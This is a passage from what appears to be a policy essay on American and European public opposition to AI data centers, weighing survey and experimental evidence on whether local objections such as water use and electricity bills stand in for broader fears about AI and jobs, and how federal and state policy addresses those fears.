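Ansolabehere's Harvard poll led to nearly the opposite conclusion. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports that YouGov asked 1,000 Americans in November 2025 about four kinds of local project. Ansolabehere converted their answers to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, above a petrochemical plant (0.37) and somewhat below a car factory (0.57) and an e-commerce warehouse (0.61). He concluded that people judge data centers the way they judge other big industrial projects, as a mix of benefits and burdens.

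He then looked at which beliefs went with support. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. But people who expected higher prices also tended to expect pollution and a lower quality of life in their community. When he accounted for those beliefs, along with beliefs about jobs and growth, the link between prices and support shrank by about half. The expected effect on the community's quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as anything else.

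This analysis could not have found that views of AI mattered, because they were not among the five beliefs it included. Milltown included views of AI and found that they mattered. Either result can mislead, because a regression, the statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, can separate only the factors that researchers measured.

Suppose 100 people trust big institutions and 100 don't, and that 20 per cent of the trusting group and 80 per cent of the distrustful group oppose a data center. Seventy of the distrustful people dislike AI, compared with 30 of the trusting people, but within each group, people who dislike AI are just as likely to oppose the data center as those who don't. Across both groups, 62 per cent of people who dislike AI oppose the data center, compared with 38 per cent of the rest. A pollster who never asks about trust might well conclude that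 dislike of AI is driving the opposition, though in this example it has no effect. The Virginia finding about distrust suggests that something like this could be happening in Milltown's survey.

Quality of life is hard to interpret as a factor for a different reason. "Would a data center make life here worse?" is so close to "Do you oppose it?" that the answers were almost bound to match. A woman may feel that a data center would spoil her town because she hates AI, and she would appear in the Harvard results as concerned about quality of life. The Harvard and Milltown results could therefore both be right.

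Ansolabehere's poll may also be out of date. The public was evenly divided in November 2025, but by September 2026 Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) was reporting that data centers had fallen to the bottom of a list of possible developments.

### Twelve points in four months

Repeated surveys can show which opinions move together. Annenberg asked a national sample about data centers and AI in February and March 2026, and again between 16 June and 19 July. Opposition to new local data centers rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The share expecting AI to harm the country over the next ten years went from 42 to 39 per cent, too small a difference to count as change. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68 per cent.

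The public's view of AI is mostly negative. Annenberg asked people whether AI would do good or harm in 13 areas, and subtracted the percentage expecting harm from the percentage expecting benefit. Only medical research had a positive score, at +41 points. Government services (−7) and education (−11) were mildly negative. Scores were much lower for competition with China (−38), the accuracy of online news (−39), jobs (−46) and children's safety online (−50). Privacy scored lowest at −63, with 6 per cent expecting benefit and 69 per cent harm.

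That last rating matters beyond data centers. People rated privacy even lower than jobs when no regulator was listening, so they had no reason to pick privacy just because regulators can act on it and hardly any can act on jobs. This makes it hard to argue that complaints about privacy are mostly disguised fears about work, though years of news about privacy cases may have taught people what to worry about.

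Annenberg also compared people by how much they use AI. Among those who hadn't used it in the past month, 54 per cent expected it to harm the country, against 29 per cent of heavy users. But the two groups differed little on data centers, which 64 per cent of non-users and 60 per cent of heavy users opposed. This is probably the best single piece of evidence against the strong version of the proxy thesis, because if data centers were simply a stand-in for AI, heavy users should have opposed them much less than non-users did.

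That argument has two weaknesses. First, according to Annenberg's researchers, heavy users share the worries about privacy and jobs, so they might be expressing those fears by objecting to data centers while remaining hopeful about AI in general. Second, Caltech researchers found that people who used AI chatbots more were noticeably more supportive of a local "hyperscale" (very large) data center.

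Opposition to data centers rose 12 points while dislike of AI stayed level. That dislike can't by itself explain the rise, but this is the pattern we would expect if people voice their concerns about AI when a venue becomes available. Suppose many people had disliked AI for some time but saw no way to act on it. Then local moratoria spread, planning boards filled up, and opposing a data center became something a person could usefully do. Opposition would rise even if feelings about AI didn't change.

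If this explanation is right, the rise should also be concentrated among people who were already negative about AI in the spring. They were about 40 per cent of adults, so if they accounted for all 12 points, opposition among them must have risen by 30 points. A rise of 12 points among both admirers and critics of AI would suggest that the new opposition had little to do with AI. Annenberg compared the two totals in its announcement but didn't break down the rise by people's earlier views of AI.

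The simplest alternative explanation is that people changed their minds about what data centers do. In January 2026, 38 per cent of Americans told Pew that data centers were bad for home energy costs, and 39 per cent said they were bad for the environment. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that by September the public had become more negative on both, though many people were still unsure or had never heard much about data centers. Public First also found that the belief that data centers drain resources grew between January and July. Beliefs about local effects changed while beliefs about AI did not, as one would expect if people meant what they said about water and bills. However, people may have turned against data centers first and then come to think worse of their effects.

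Party politics is another possible explanation. In January, 33 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data center within three miles of their home, according to Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). By July it was 53 per cent, while the figure among Donald Trump's voters rose from 26 to 33 per cent. The much steeper rise among Harris voters suggests that some Democrats were following Democratic politicians. Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) counted 579 campaign advertisements that mentioned data centers, virtually all of them hostile and almost 80 per cent from Democrats. Many presumably ran after Annenberg had finished its interviews, so they may better explain why overall opposition in Politico's own poll kept rising, from 41 per cent in July to 50 per cent in October.

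Developers were also proposing more data centers, so more people had one to object to. And venues may result from opposition as much as cause it, since councils tend to pass moratoria after residents complain. New York's statewide pause came on 14 July, when Annenberg had only five days of interviewing left, so it can't have contributed much to the 12 points. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to survey the same people repeatedly, both in counties with an upcoming hearing and in similar counties without one.

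### When people blame something else

All these surveys rely on people who fear AI being aware that they do. But research on automation suggests that people can feel the effects of a technology and blame something else.

Of about 3,650 people who named the country's most important problem in the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, three mentioned automation or technology. Yet workers whose jobs were more likely to be automated were also more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and to oppose free trade agreements, even after allowing for education, income, party and attitudes to other ethnic groups. The pattern held among workers such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, who face almost no competition from imports. A waiter whose job a machine might take would gain little economically from restricting trade, so if he opposes it, he is probably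 blaming foreigners for an insecurity that has another source.

The political scientist Nicole Wu tested the idea with a survey experiment in *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (2023). Wu argues that Americans like technology even though they worry that it will displace workers. When they think about that threat, they therefore have little interest in restricting machines and prefer to protect workers with measures against foreigners, which they believe could improve wages and job prospects.

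In three experiments by Baobao Zhang, reported in Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), making people more aware of workplace automation did not reduce their opposition to globalization or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for automation. This suggests that they had not simply mistaken the cause of job losses. They may have had other reasons for opposing globalization, or they may have kept blaming it even after hearing a better explanation.

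A resident who blames a data center has at least found the right industry, unlike the waiter who blames imports and is angry at people who have nothing to do with his problem. In 2016 automation had no obvious physical site for people to oppose, and few politicians were campaigning against it. A decade later it has buildings with owners, and county governments discuss them at their meetings. Americans also now expect AI to do far more harm than good to jobs. The unease once directed at trade could plausibly now be directed at data centers, and the people who feel it might sincerely say they are worried about water.

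If people opposed data centers because they feared for their own jobs, opposition ought to vary with the kind of work they do. Gallup found no meaningful differences by education or income, which is one small reason to doubt that explanation. But the programs that data centers run can draft a lawyer's letter as easily as a clerk's, so the fear may be spread more evenly than it was in 2016. Matching people's occupations to their views on data centers, as researchers did for trade and immigration, would be a better test.

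## What experiments show about frames and removed objections

A woman who tells a pollster that she opposes a data center because of its water use may not know whether she would still oppose it if it used none. An experiment can get closer to an answer by randomly assigning people to read about either a data center that drains the local aquifer or one that uses hardly any water. Fewer people in the second group should object if water is the reason for the opposition, but about as many should if it stands in for another concern.

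### Four versions of one building

Suppose researchers write four versions of a proposal for a data center. The center will either run AI programs or store hospital records, and the developer either has or hasn't solved the local problems of water, noise and electricity bills. Each participant reads one version. The table shows invented percentages of participants who oppose the proposal under each of three explanations for opposition.

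| Version | Only local problems matter | Strong proxy thesis | Both matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, local problems unsolved | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| AI, local problems solved | 15% | 55% | 35% |
| Hospital records, local problems unsolved | 60% | 20% | 45% |
| Hospital records, local problems solved | 15% | 15% | 20% |

All three explanations predict the same opposition to the first version, which is the one most polls cover. The second version only partly separates them. If 55 per cent still objected after the developer had dealt with water, noise and bills, the reason could be AI, but it could also be traffic or the loss of farmland, which the developer had not addressed. The third version helps because it keeps the local problems the same and changes only what the computers do.

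No published experiment seems to include all four versions. Researchers and pollsters have tried parts of such an experiment, often without assigning people at random.

### Seventeen swimming pools

Some commentators think people object to data centers' water use because they don't know how much water other industries use. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, tested this on 2,247 registered voters in December 2025. Everyone read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in one month, and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity, to train an AI model. A random third read nothing more. Another third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. The rest also read that the electricity would power 100,000 homes or a new aluminium smelter for a month.

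More than 60 per cent of respondents opposed a local data center and more than a quarter were unsure, and the comparisons made little difference. That counts against the idea that people would worry less if they had some context. It is weak evidence for the proxy thesis, though, because the data center used the same amount of water in every version. The comparisons could also push people in opposite directions, since seven golf courses may sound modest while 100,000 homes may sound like a lot. With about 750 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points.

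There may also have been few people for the water comparison to persuade. In a later Caltech survey, only 27 per cent named water use as their major concern about data centers, and another 12 per cent named groundwater contamination.

### What would it take to change your mind?

Developers often offer a town something in return for a data center. The UVA National Security Institute ran a randomised experiment with four conditions to find out which kinds of community investment people would prefer. It asked participants for their views before and after the treatment, so researchers can see who changed their mind and attribute the change to the type of investment. But an investment compensates for a harm without removing it, so a resident who comes to support the data center after the developer promises a new school may still expect it to drain her well.

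In June 2026, the same institute asked 2,642 people who didn't support a local data center to imagine that a technology company would negotiate a one-time tax rebate for every resident, and to say how large it would have to be for them to accept the data center. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 per cent wanted more than $1 million. The median rose with income, from $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 to $50,000 for those earning over $150,000.

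This was a hypothetical question with no comparison group, and nobody stood to receive any money. The UVA National Security Institute calculated that paying a typical county's residents the median price would cost a developer $240 million. Still, most people did name a price, which is weak evidence against the strong proxy thesis, because $10,000 would be little compensation for someone who expects AI to end her career. The people who wanted more than $1 million might object to AI on principle, or they might just love where they live.

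### Promises about power and promises about AI

*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, October 2026) reports a poll that came closer to removing the stated objection. It found that AI companies could weaken support for statewide moratoria by committing to pay for related electricity costs and to reduce local environmental damage. The direction of this result fits sincere concern about bills and pollution. But even the strong proxy thesis allows for a small drop in support, so how far the result counts against that thesis depends on how much support remained.

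Two other polls tested different reassurances and found much larger changes. Climate Power's *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026), from an American group that campaigns for clean energy, found that opponents of data centers powered by fossil fuels outnumbered supporters by 16 percentage points. When the power was clean, supporters led by 25 points, a shift of 41 points.

The second poll tested a remedy for worries about AI and did not address power or water. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. With no rules specific to AI, 57 per cent wanted to keep a local data center out and 21 per cent would allow it. With safety guardrails attached, 38 per cent were opposed and 47 per cent were in favour. Net support rose by 45 points, slightly more than in Climate Power's poll.

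Clean electricity and AI safety rules address separate worries, one about smoke from gas turbines and the other about controlling AI. Taken literally, the two results mean that many people hold both worries and that relieving either one wins some of them over. That would fit the mild proxy thesis, in which dislike of AI adds to ordinary local objections.

But people may also prefer almost any proposal that comes with a reassurance over one that doesn't. "No AI-specific rules" sounds reckless, so it may have raised opposition above its usual level before the guardrails lowered it. Each organisation also tested a reassurance close to its own cause. Small changes in the choices offered made a large difference to the results. The AI Policy Institute reports that more than 70 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans would accept a data center built alongside guardrails, but that only 47 per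 cent favoured one. These figures can't be answers to the same question, and the higher ones probably come from a question that compared a regulated data center with an unregulated one.

When the same people answer both versions of a question, they can guess what the pollster is testing. A February 2026 Echelon Insights poll, described in FXBG Advance's *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers* (2026), asked 1,002 voters about a data center planned for their community. Another question, which began "If you knew that," added that the data center was being used to train AI. That wording may lead voters to suspect that the new fact should matter and to change their answers accordingly.

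The best randomised evidence on removed objections may come from Germany. Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented proposals. The researchers vary the proposals' features randomly and independently, so they can estimate the effect of each feature separately. People strongly preferred data centers run by German or European companies to those run by American or Chinese ones. This effect was large even compared with the effects of substantial rises in electricity prices and of different energy sources.

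A change of owner doesn't alter how much water or power a data center needs, so these Germans cared about who controls it as well as its local effects. They also cared about prices and emissions, which the strong proxy thesis would lead us to doubt. However, preferring a European operator doesn't imply disliking AI, since many people who chose one might be happy for it to run AI programs. In a separate part of the study, Heering and Voeten reminded people of the case for digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own digital infrastructure. This only marginally increased support for building more data centers, so the ownership of a specific project affected people's views more than the general argument did.

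### When people don't believe the promise

People may still oppose a project after the developer promises to solve its local problems because they don't believe the promise, so their continued opposition doesn't prove a hidden motive. In the invented table, solving the local problems cuts opposition from 60 to 15 per cent if those problems are all that matter. If only one participant in five believes the developer has solved them, opposition falls by 9 points, a fifth of that drop, to 51 per cent. A researcher who didn't ask whether participants believed the promise would see a result close to the 55 per cent that the strong proxy thesis predicts, even though every participant was worried about water, noise or bills.

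People do have doubts of this kind. In the University of Virginia experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills, 809 adults each judged one type of facility within ten miles of their home. Cole reports that they also rated the companies behind the facilities on whether they would break promises, alter facts or hurt the community to get ahead, and that data center developers got the worst ratings. A participant in Third Way's focus group complained that large companies take tax breaks and then "do not follow through with the jobs".

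The Rainey Center, a think tank, asked voters about a pledge announced by President Trump, under which big technology companies would build their own power plants to keep local electricity prices from rising. Fifty-six per cent supported the pledge and 14 per cent opposed it, but only 15 per cent thought a voluntary commitment was enough, and 61 per cent wanted Congress to make it law. Some of those people may favour legislation in general, but the gap suggests that a developer's promise alone is a poor way to remove an objection.

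The Virginia experiment also points to a reason for opposition other than expected harm. Participants expected data centers to benefit their town less than any of the other three facilities would, and to benefit the country more than the town. In written comments, a third of those judging a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favourably. Only 15 per cent of those judging a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of that group were sceptical. Even if a developer fixes the noise and water problems, a resident who expects no benefit from the data center still has no particular reason to want it.

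Researchers could measure disbelief by varying how firm the guarantee is. One group would read that the developer promises not to raise anyone's bill, another that it has deposited money to cover any increase, and a third that state law makes it pay. If opposition fell steadily from the first group to the third, disbelief would explain part of the opposition that remained after the bare promise. If opposition stayed level even among people who said they believed the guarantee, bills would seem a much less important reason for it.

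### Whether one fear pushes out another

Critics have long argued that warnings about human extinction from AI draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses recorded before the data were collected.

In 2024, researchers recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for every group.

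The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The next table compares ratings of immediate harms between people who saw these headlines and the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second study | Third study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
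| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious they would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold three or four would pass by chance alone. After they adjusted for this, only the first figure, +0.18, clearly differed from zero. It shows that people who read about catastrophe became slightly more worried about present harms, which is the opposite of distraction. The only sign of distraction, the −0.42, narrowly missed the threshold after the adjustment and disappeared when they repeated the measurement on a larger sample.

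Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Job losses, bias and misinformation were among the harms that worried them most. So hearing that AI may escape human control doesn't seem to make people stop worrying about their jobs, at least in the few minutes before they answer the questions.

The finding is harder to apply to a court or a planning board, because a participant can rate two dangers at nine out of ten, while a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some people to rank the dangers, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats their result as evidence about individuals that doesn't establish what regulators and funders attend to. It discusses the result alongside an argument by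 Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, because officials can neglect a harm that the public still worries about.

A venue also limits which concerns count. A judge in a copyright case tells an illustrator that her lost commissions matter only as far as they bear on copyright. Reading a headline about extinction, by contrast, adds a worry and leaves the old ones in place. Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect of reading about extinction.

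### Who should regulate, and for what purpose

An experiment could describe the same AI system to different people as a threat to jobs, copyright, privacy or safety, then ask how strictly the government should regulate it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare all four descriptions. The closest is a conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

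Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether regulation would be national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 points. Who would be in charge and whether regulation would be national or international each mattered about a quarter as much.

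These results suggest that safety is a useful argument for someone who wants AI regulated, whatever her underlying worry. But Lundgren and Tallberg compared safety only with innovation, so we don't know whether people would have responded more strongly to a proposal that put jobs first.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked separately about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after giving participants a short account of the benefits and risks of each. People wanted governments in charge of AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between governments and technology companies for AI in the workplace. This is surprising if fear of losing work drives people towards official venues. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept more private authority at work because companies are the main users of AI there. Participants may also have had little idea what a government regulator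 could do about a lost job. Support for regulating AI didn't vary noticeably with occupation either, so the people most exposed to replacement may not be the ones asking for rules.

### An experiment that would vary the venue

Lundgren and Tallberg varied who would regulate AI, but their participants were choosing a regulator rather than taking a complaint to one. No experiment seems to have varied the venue while keeping the facts the same, which would test the routing claim directly.

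Such an experiment could start by asking 1,200 adults to write a few sentences about what worries them most about AI. A month later, they all read the same account of a planned data center that will use groundwater and run bookkeeping software expected to replace workers in the area. The researchers then ask everyone to write a letter about it, but randomly vary the recipient. One group writes to a planning board and is told the board can consider water, noise and traffic. A second writes to a labor agency that can consider employment, a third to a legislator who can consider anything, and a fourth only to the researchers. People who don't know which group each letter came from then record the grounds it gives.

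With 300 letters in each group, the researchers would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference if, say, 20 per cent of one group mentioned jobs and 30 per cent of the other did. They should also ask participants privately about their worries again, straight after the letter and a month later. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) offers a model for these follow-ups, describing an experiment that surveyed people before and after they read a packet of texts. The survey covered both the replacement of workers and the loss of human control, and participants also completed a writing task in their own words.

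The three mechanisms behind routing would produce different results. If people choose their grounds strategically, those writing to the planning board will write about water but still say privately that they are worried about jobs. If attribution is the mechanism, their private answers will also shift towards water and stay there a month later. If it is filtering, they will write to the board about jobs anyway, and jobs will drop out only when an official marks which parts of the letter the board may consider. If all four groups write much the same letter and it matches what they said a month earlier, routing at this stage is probably rare.

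Participants might take less care over a letter to an imaginary board than over a letter to a real one. A town with a real application pending could avoid this problem at little extra cost, because it already has to notify residents of the hearing. It could send a random half of households the usual notice and the other half a notice that also lists what the board may consider, then compare the comments it receives.

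## Which risks end up with attention and remedies

People who sue, testify or write to an agency mostly hope for a result, such as a payment, a permit condition or a law. If they often argue about AI on whatever grounds the venue accepts, we would expect the results to cluster around those grounds and do little about lost work. American federal documents about AI show roughly that pattern, although it may have other explanations.

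### Twenty-four risks in 684 documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a study linked to MIT, covers 684 federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The documents include bills, enacted laws, executive orders and agency guidance whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each document on 24 AI risks. A document scored 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk in a few sentences at most, and 3 if it clearly described measures against the risk, usually in at least a paragraph.

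Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those mentions that scored a 3. Privacy, for example, came up in 184 of the 684 documents, a breadth of 26.9 per cent. Forty-eight of those 184 described measures in detail, a depth of 26.1 per cent.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | Documents with detailed measures | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
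| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 | 40.1% |
| Unreliable AI | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
| Races between developers or countries | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
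| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
| Inequality and worse or fewer jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

The risk closest to the illustrator's worry is devaluation of human effort, which includes AI reproducing human creativity and disrupting creative industries. Of the risks the documents mentioned, it is the only one for which no document described measures against it.

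Fears of losing control of AI are spread over several rows. Dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or helping to develop weapons, came up fairly often. AI pursuing its own goals came up in 38 documents, and multi-agent risks, in which AI systems collude or set off failures in one another, came up in nine.

Hung and colleagues suggest that officials pay more attention to risks that fit an established regulatory category, such as privacy or computer security. Gaps in attention tend to appear where harm is indirect or nobody is clearly responsible for it. This resembles the idea that a loss becomes a grievance only when there is someone to blame.

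Their own figures only partly support the explanation. Security weaknesses came up nine times as often as jobs, but documents that mentioned security weaknesses were hardly more likely than those that mentioned jobs to describe measures in detail. Races between developers ranked fourth even though they have no obvious regulator. Environmental harm has had agencies and permits for half a century, yet only two documents described detailed measures against environmental harm from AI.

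### Experts and the public

The researchers compared these documents with a survey of 272 experts, who had rated how vulnerable 14 economic sectors were to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts considered finance extremely vulnerable to fraud (a rating of 5), but only 20 per cent of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance. The researchers converted the rating to 1.0 and the percentage to 0.2, which gave a gap of about 0.8. Finance and health care had the largest overall gaps after accounting for depth.

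This comparison ranks sectors, not risks, so it can't show whether experts think the government should write more about jobs and less about security. It also makes finance and health care look more neglected than they are, because the study leaves out the extensive general regulation that covers both.

The sector counts give some idea of which workers federal officials had in mind. Only 36 documents mention the sector that includes call centres and office support firms, and none describes in detail how to govern AI there. Arts, entertainment and recreation had 47 mentions, 12 of them detailed. Public administration had 392, 269 of them detailed.

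The public's priorities overlap only partly with those in federal documents. Privacy, children's safety online and jobs got the worst ratings in Annenberg's summer survey, in that order. Federal documents mention privacy about five times as often as jobs. Exposure to toxic content, the category closest to children's safety, is mentioned about as rarely as jobs, but nearly half of the mentions of toxic content come with detailed measures. One reason may be that officials have long written rules about harmful content, while few agree on what a rule against automation should require.

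About two in three Americans see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll cited in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Polls and documents aren't strictly comparable, though, because a poll respondent can worry about every risk at once and doesn't have to propose a solution.

### What the count leaves out

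Hung and colleagues gave proposals and enacted laws equal weight, so a bill that died in committee counts as much as a major executive order. A high score therefore shows that officials wrote about a risk, but not necessarily that they acted on it.

A bigger limitation here is that AGORA excludes most laws that apply to AI but don't mention it. These include copyright, zoning, negligence and charity law, which people rely on when they take a concern about AI to whatever venue is available. The count would not include the Anthropic settlement or the safety conditions that two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI. Copyright suits by illustrators who had lost work would not increase the number of federal AI documents about jobs, however many were filed.

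The scoring also has problems. The project behind it chose its language model after a trial on only six documents. A document counted towards a risk only if it discussed the risk itself, so a bill that funded AI training for workers without mentioning job losses presumably didn't count. None of the 24 categories is specifically about copyright.

The depth figure for jobs is fragile because it is based on few documents. If members of Congress introduced ten more bills on AI and jobs, all with detailed measures, depth would nearly double, from 19 to 37 per cent, while the number of documents mentioning the risk would rise only from 36 to 46.

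Low coverage of jobs therefore doesn't prove that routing has drawn attention away from them. People worried about environmental harm can go to planning boards, permit offices and courts, while people worried about automation have far fewer venues. Yet federal AI documents mention the two risks almost equally often. If a missing venue were the main reason for low coverage, we would expect a larger difference.

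Hung and colleagues offer a different reason, which is that people find it hard to agree on who should gain and who should lose. Timing may matter too. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025, as Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. The count of federal documents ended in January 2026, before most of that increase. Repeating the count for 2026 would help separate the explanations, because a jump in documents about jobs would suggest that officials had mostly been waiting for the layoffs.

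### Laws about lost work itself

By December 2026, a few states had begun to deal with AI job losses directly, mostly by requiring employers to report them. In 2025, New York's labor department began requiring employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI is involved. According to Giella, no notice cited AI in the following year.

That is hard to reconcile with the national figures on job cuts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, blamed unclear guidance about what counts and whether employers have to answer. Employers may also have more reason to mention AI to investors, who may take AI-related cuts as a sign of efficiency, than to a labor department, which might ask awkward questions about them. If so, companies too tailor the reasons they give to the venue.

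A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 also covers AI in layoff notices. California went further on 30 September, when Governor Newsom signed four laws on AI at work. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's labor federation sponsored the two Senate bills, SB 951 and SB 947, and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both over compliance costs and possible penalties.

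SB 951 is about layoffs. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show how much legislators removed before they passed it.

| Subject | An early version | New requirement in the enacted law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of job losses caused by AI | 90 days | None, so the existing 60 days apply |
| Other jobs with the same employer | Displaced workers could bid first, if the employer had more than 100 workers | None |
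| Dismissal during the notice period | Only for a substantiated cause | None |
| Failure to give notice | Back pay for up to 60 days, plus $500 a day | None, so existing penalties apply |
| A halt in hiring because of AI | Employer had to notify the state | None |

The enacted version requires a layoff notice to list the tasks that AI will take over if AI is a substantial cause of the layoff. The state must publish quarterly totals. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* confirms that the law leaves the thresholds for giving notice unchanged. The disclosure requirement fills a gap, since a California State Assembly committee analysis found that existing law did not specifically require employers to identify AI as the reason for a layoff. But the worker who receives the notice gets no new right to keep her job or move to another one. The illustrator won't get a notice because her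 clients never employed her.

SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely mainly on it, a person must check the decision against other information. Giella quotes Lorena Gonzalez, the head of the labor federation, as saying the four laws would help "ensure human control over this technology". SB 947 gives people control over individual decisions, but a manager may still fire a call centre worker because software can do her job. The two remaining laws restrict surveillance, such as the use of software to infer workers' emotions.

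The measures in Congress aimed at job losses were all still proposals. A bill that Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 would require employers, including federal agencies, to tell the Department of Labor when they lay people off because of AI, according to Giella. Many other bills focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), though Senator Ron Wyden proposed in October to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps.

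Several proposals would raise money from the industry. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's plan to use taxes on technology companies to address job losses. A bill described in Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly.

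Senator Sanders has proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies. He also wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that the bill for the pause and ban has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

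### Taxing the electricity meter

At least one AI-related tax has made more progress, but it applies to electricity rather than automation. Faivre and Cen report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Some members of Congress have suggested a similar idea, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

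A tax on replacing workers seems popular. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites a poll in which 69 per cent of working-class voters wanted to tax large corporations that replace workers with AI and spend the money on supporting workers, though the group that published the poll campaigns on such issues. But while utilities already measure how much electricity a data center uses, nobody keeps a similar record of the people a program has replaced. Ramzanali's list includes ten taxes on data centers and four on employers who automate.

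An electricity tax could still help people who lose work if the government spent the revenue on them. Faivre and Cen see an advantage in taxation because legislators don't first have to agree on whether AI training is fair use or whether it is acceptable for AI to displace artists. They also note that major tax bills can pass Congress with a simple majority, while most other bills need a larger one to overcome a Senate filibuster. A senator who cares about lost work therefore has a good reason to present it as a tax question. This is strategic routing because the senator could have raised the worry directly.

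The risk is that a company can cut its electricity tax without saving any jobs, by making its models more efficient or moving its computing somewhere with lower taxes.

### Four distortions

When people state a concern about AI that differs from their underlying worry, the outcome can be distorted in at least four ways. First, worries that have no venue tend to go unrecorded. Gupta and Ilin, for example, analyzed the public's letters to the Copyright Office and counted a letter about lost income or human extinction simply as a negative comment. A legislator who relied on their analysis would learn that people disliked AI but not that some of them feared for their jobs.

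Remedies can also be misdirected, going to whoever holds the legal right even if someone else suffers the harm. Publishers share in the Anthropic settlement because they hold rights in the books. Thomson Reuters won its case against ROSS, but the editors who wrote the copied headnotes have no claim of their own. Property rights can have the same effect in land disputes. Hill County, Texas, dropped its moratorium after a lawsuit accused it of taking property without paying. Residents who feared for their wells or jobs had no comparable claim against the county for ending the moratorium.

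A defendant can also fix only what the complaint was about and carry on, which might be called narrow compliance. This fails only those who were worried about something else. OpenAI brought ChatGPT back to Italy by meeting the regulator's privacy conditions. Those conditions helped people who cared about privacy, including anyone whose conversation titles had leaked, but did nothing for the translator who was losing clients.

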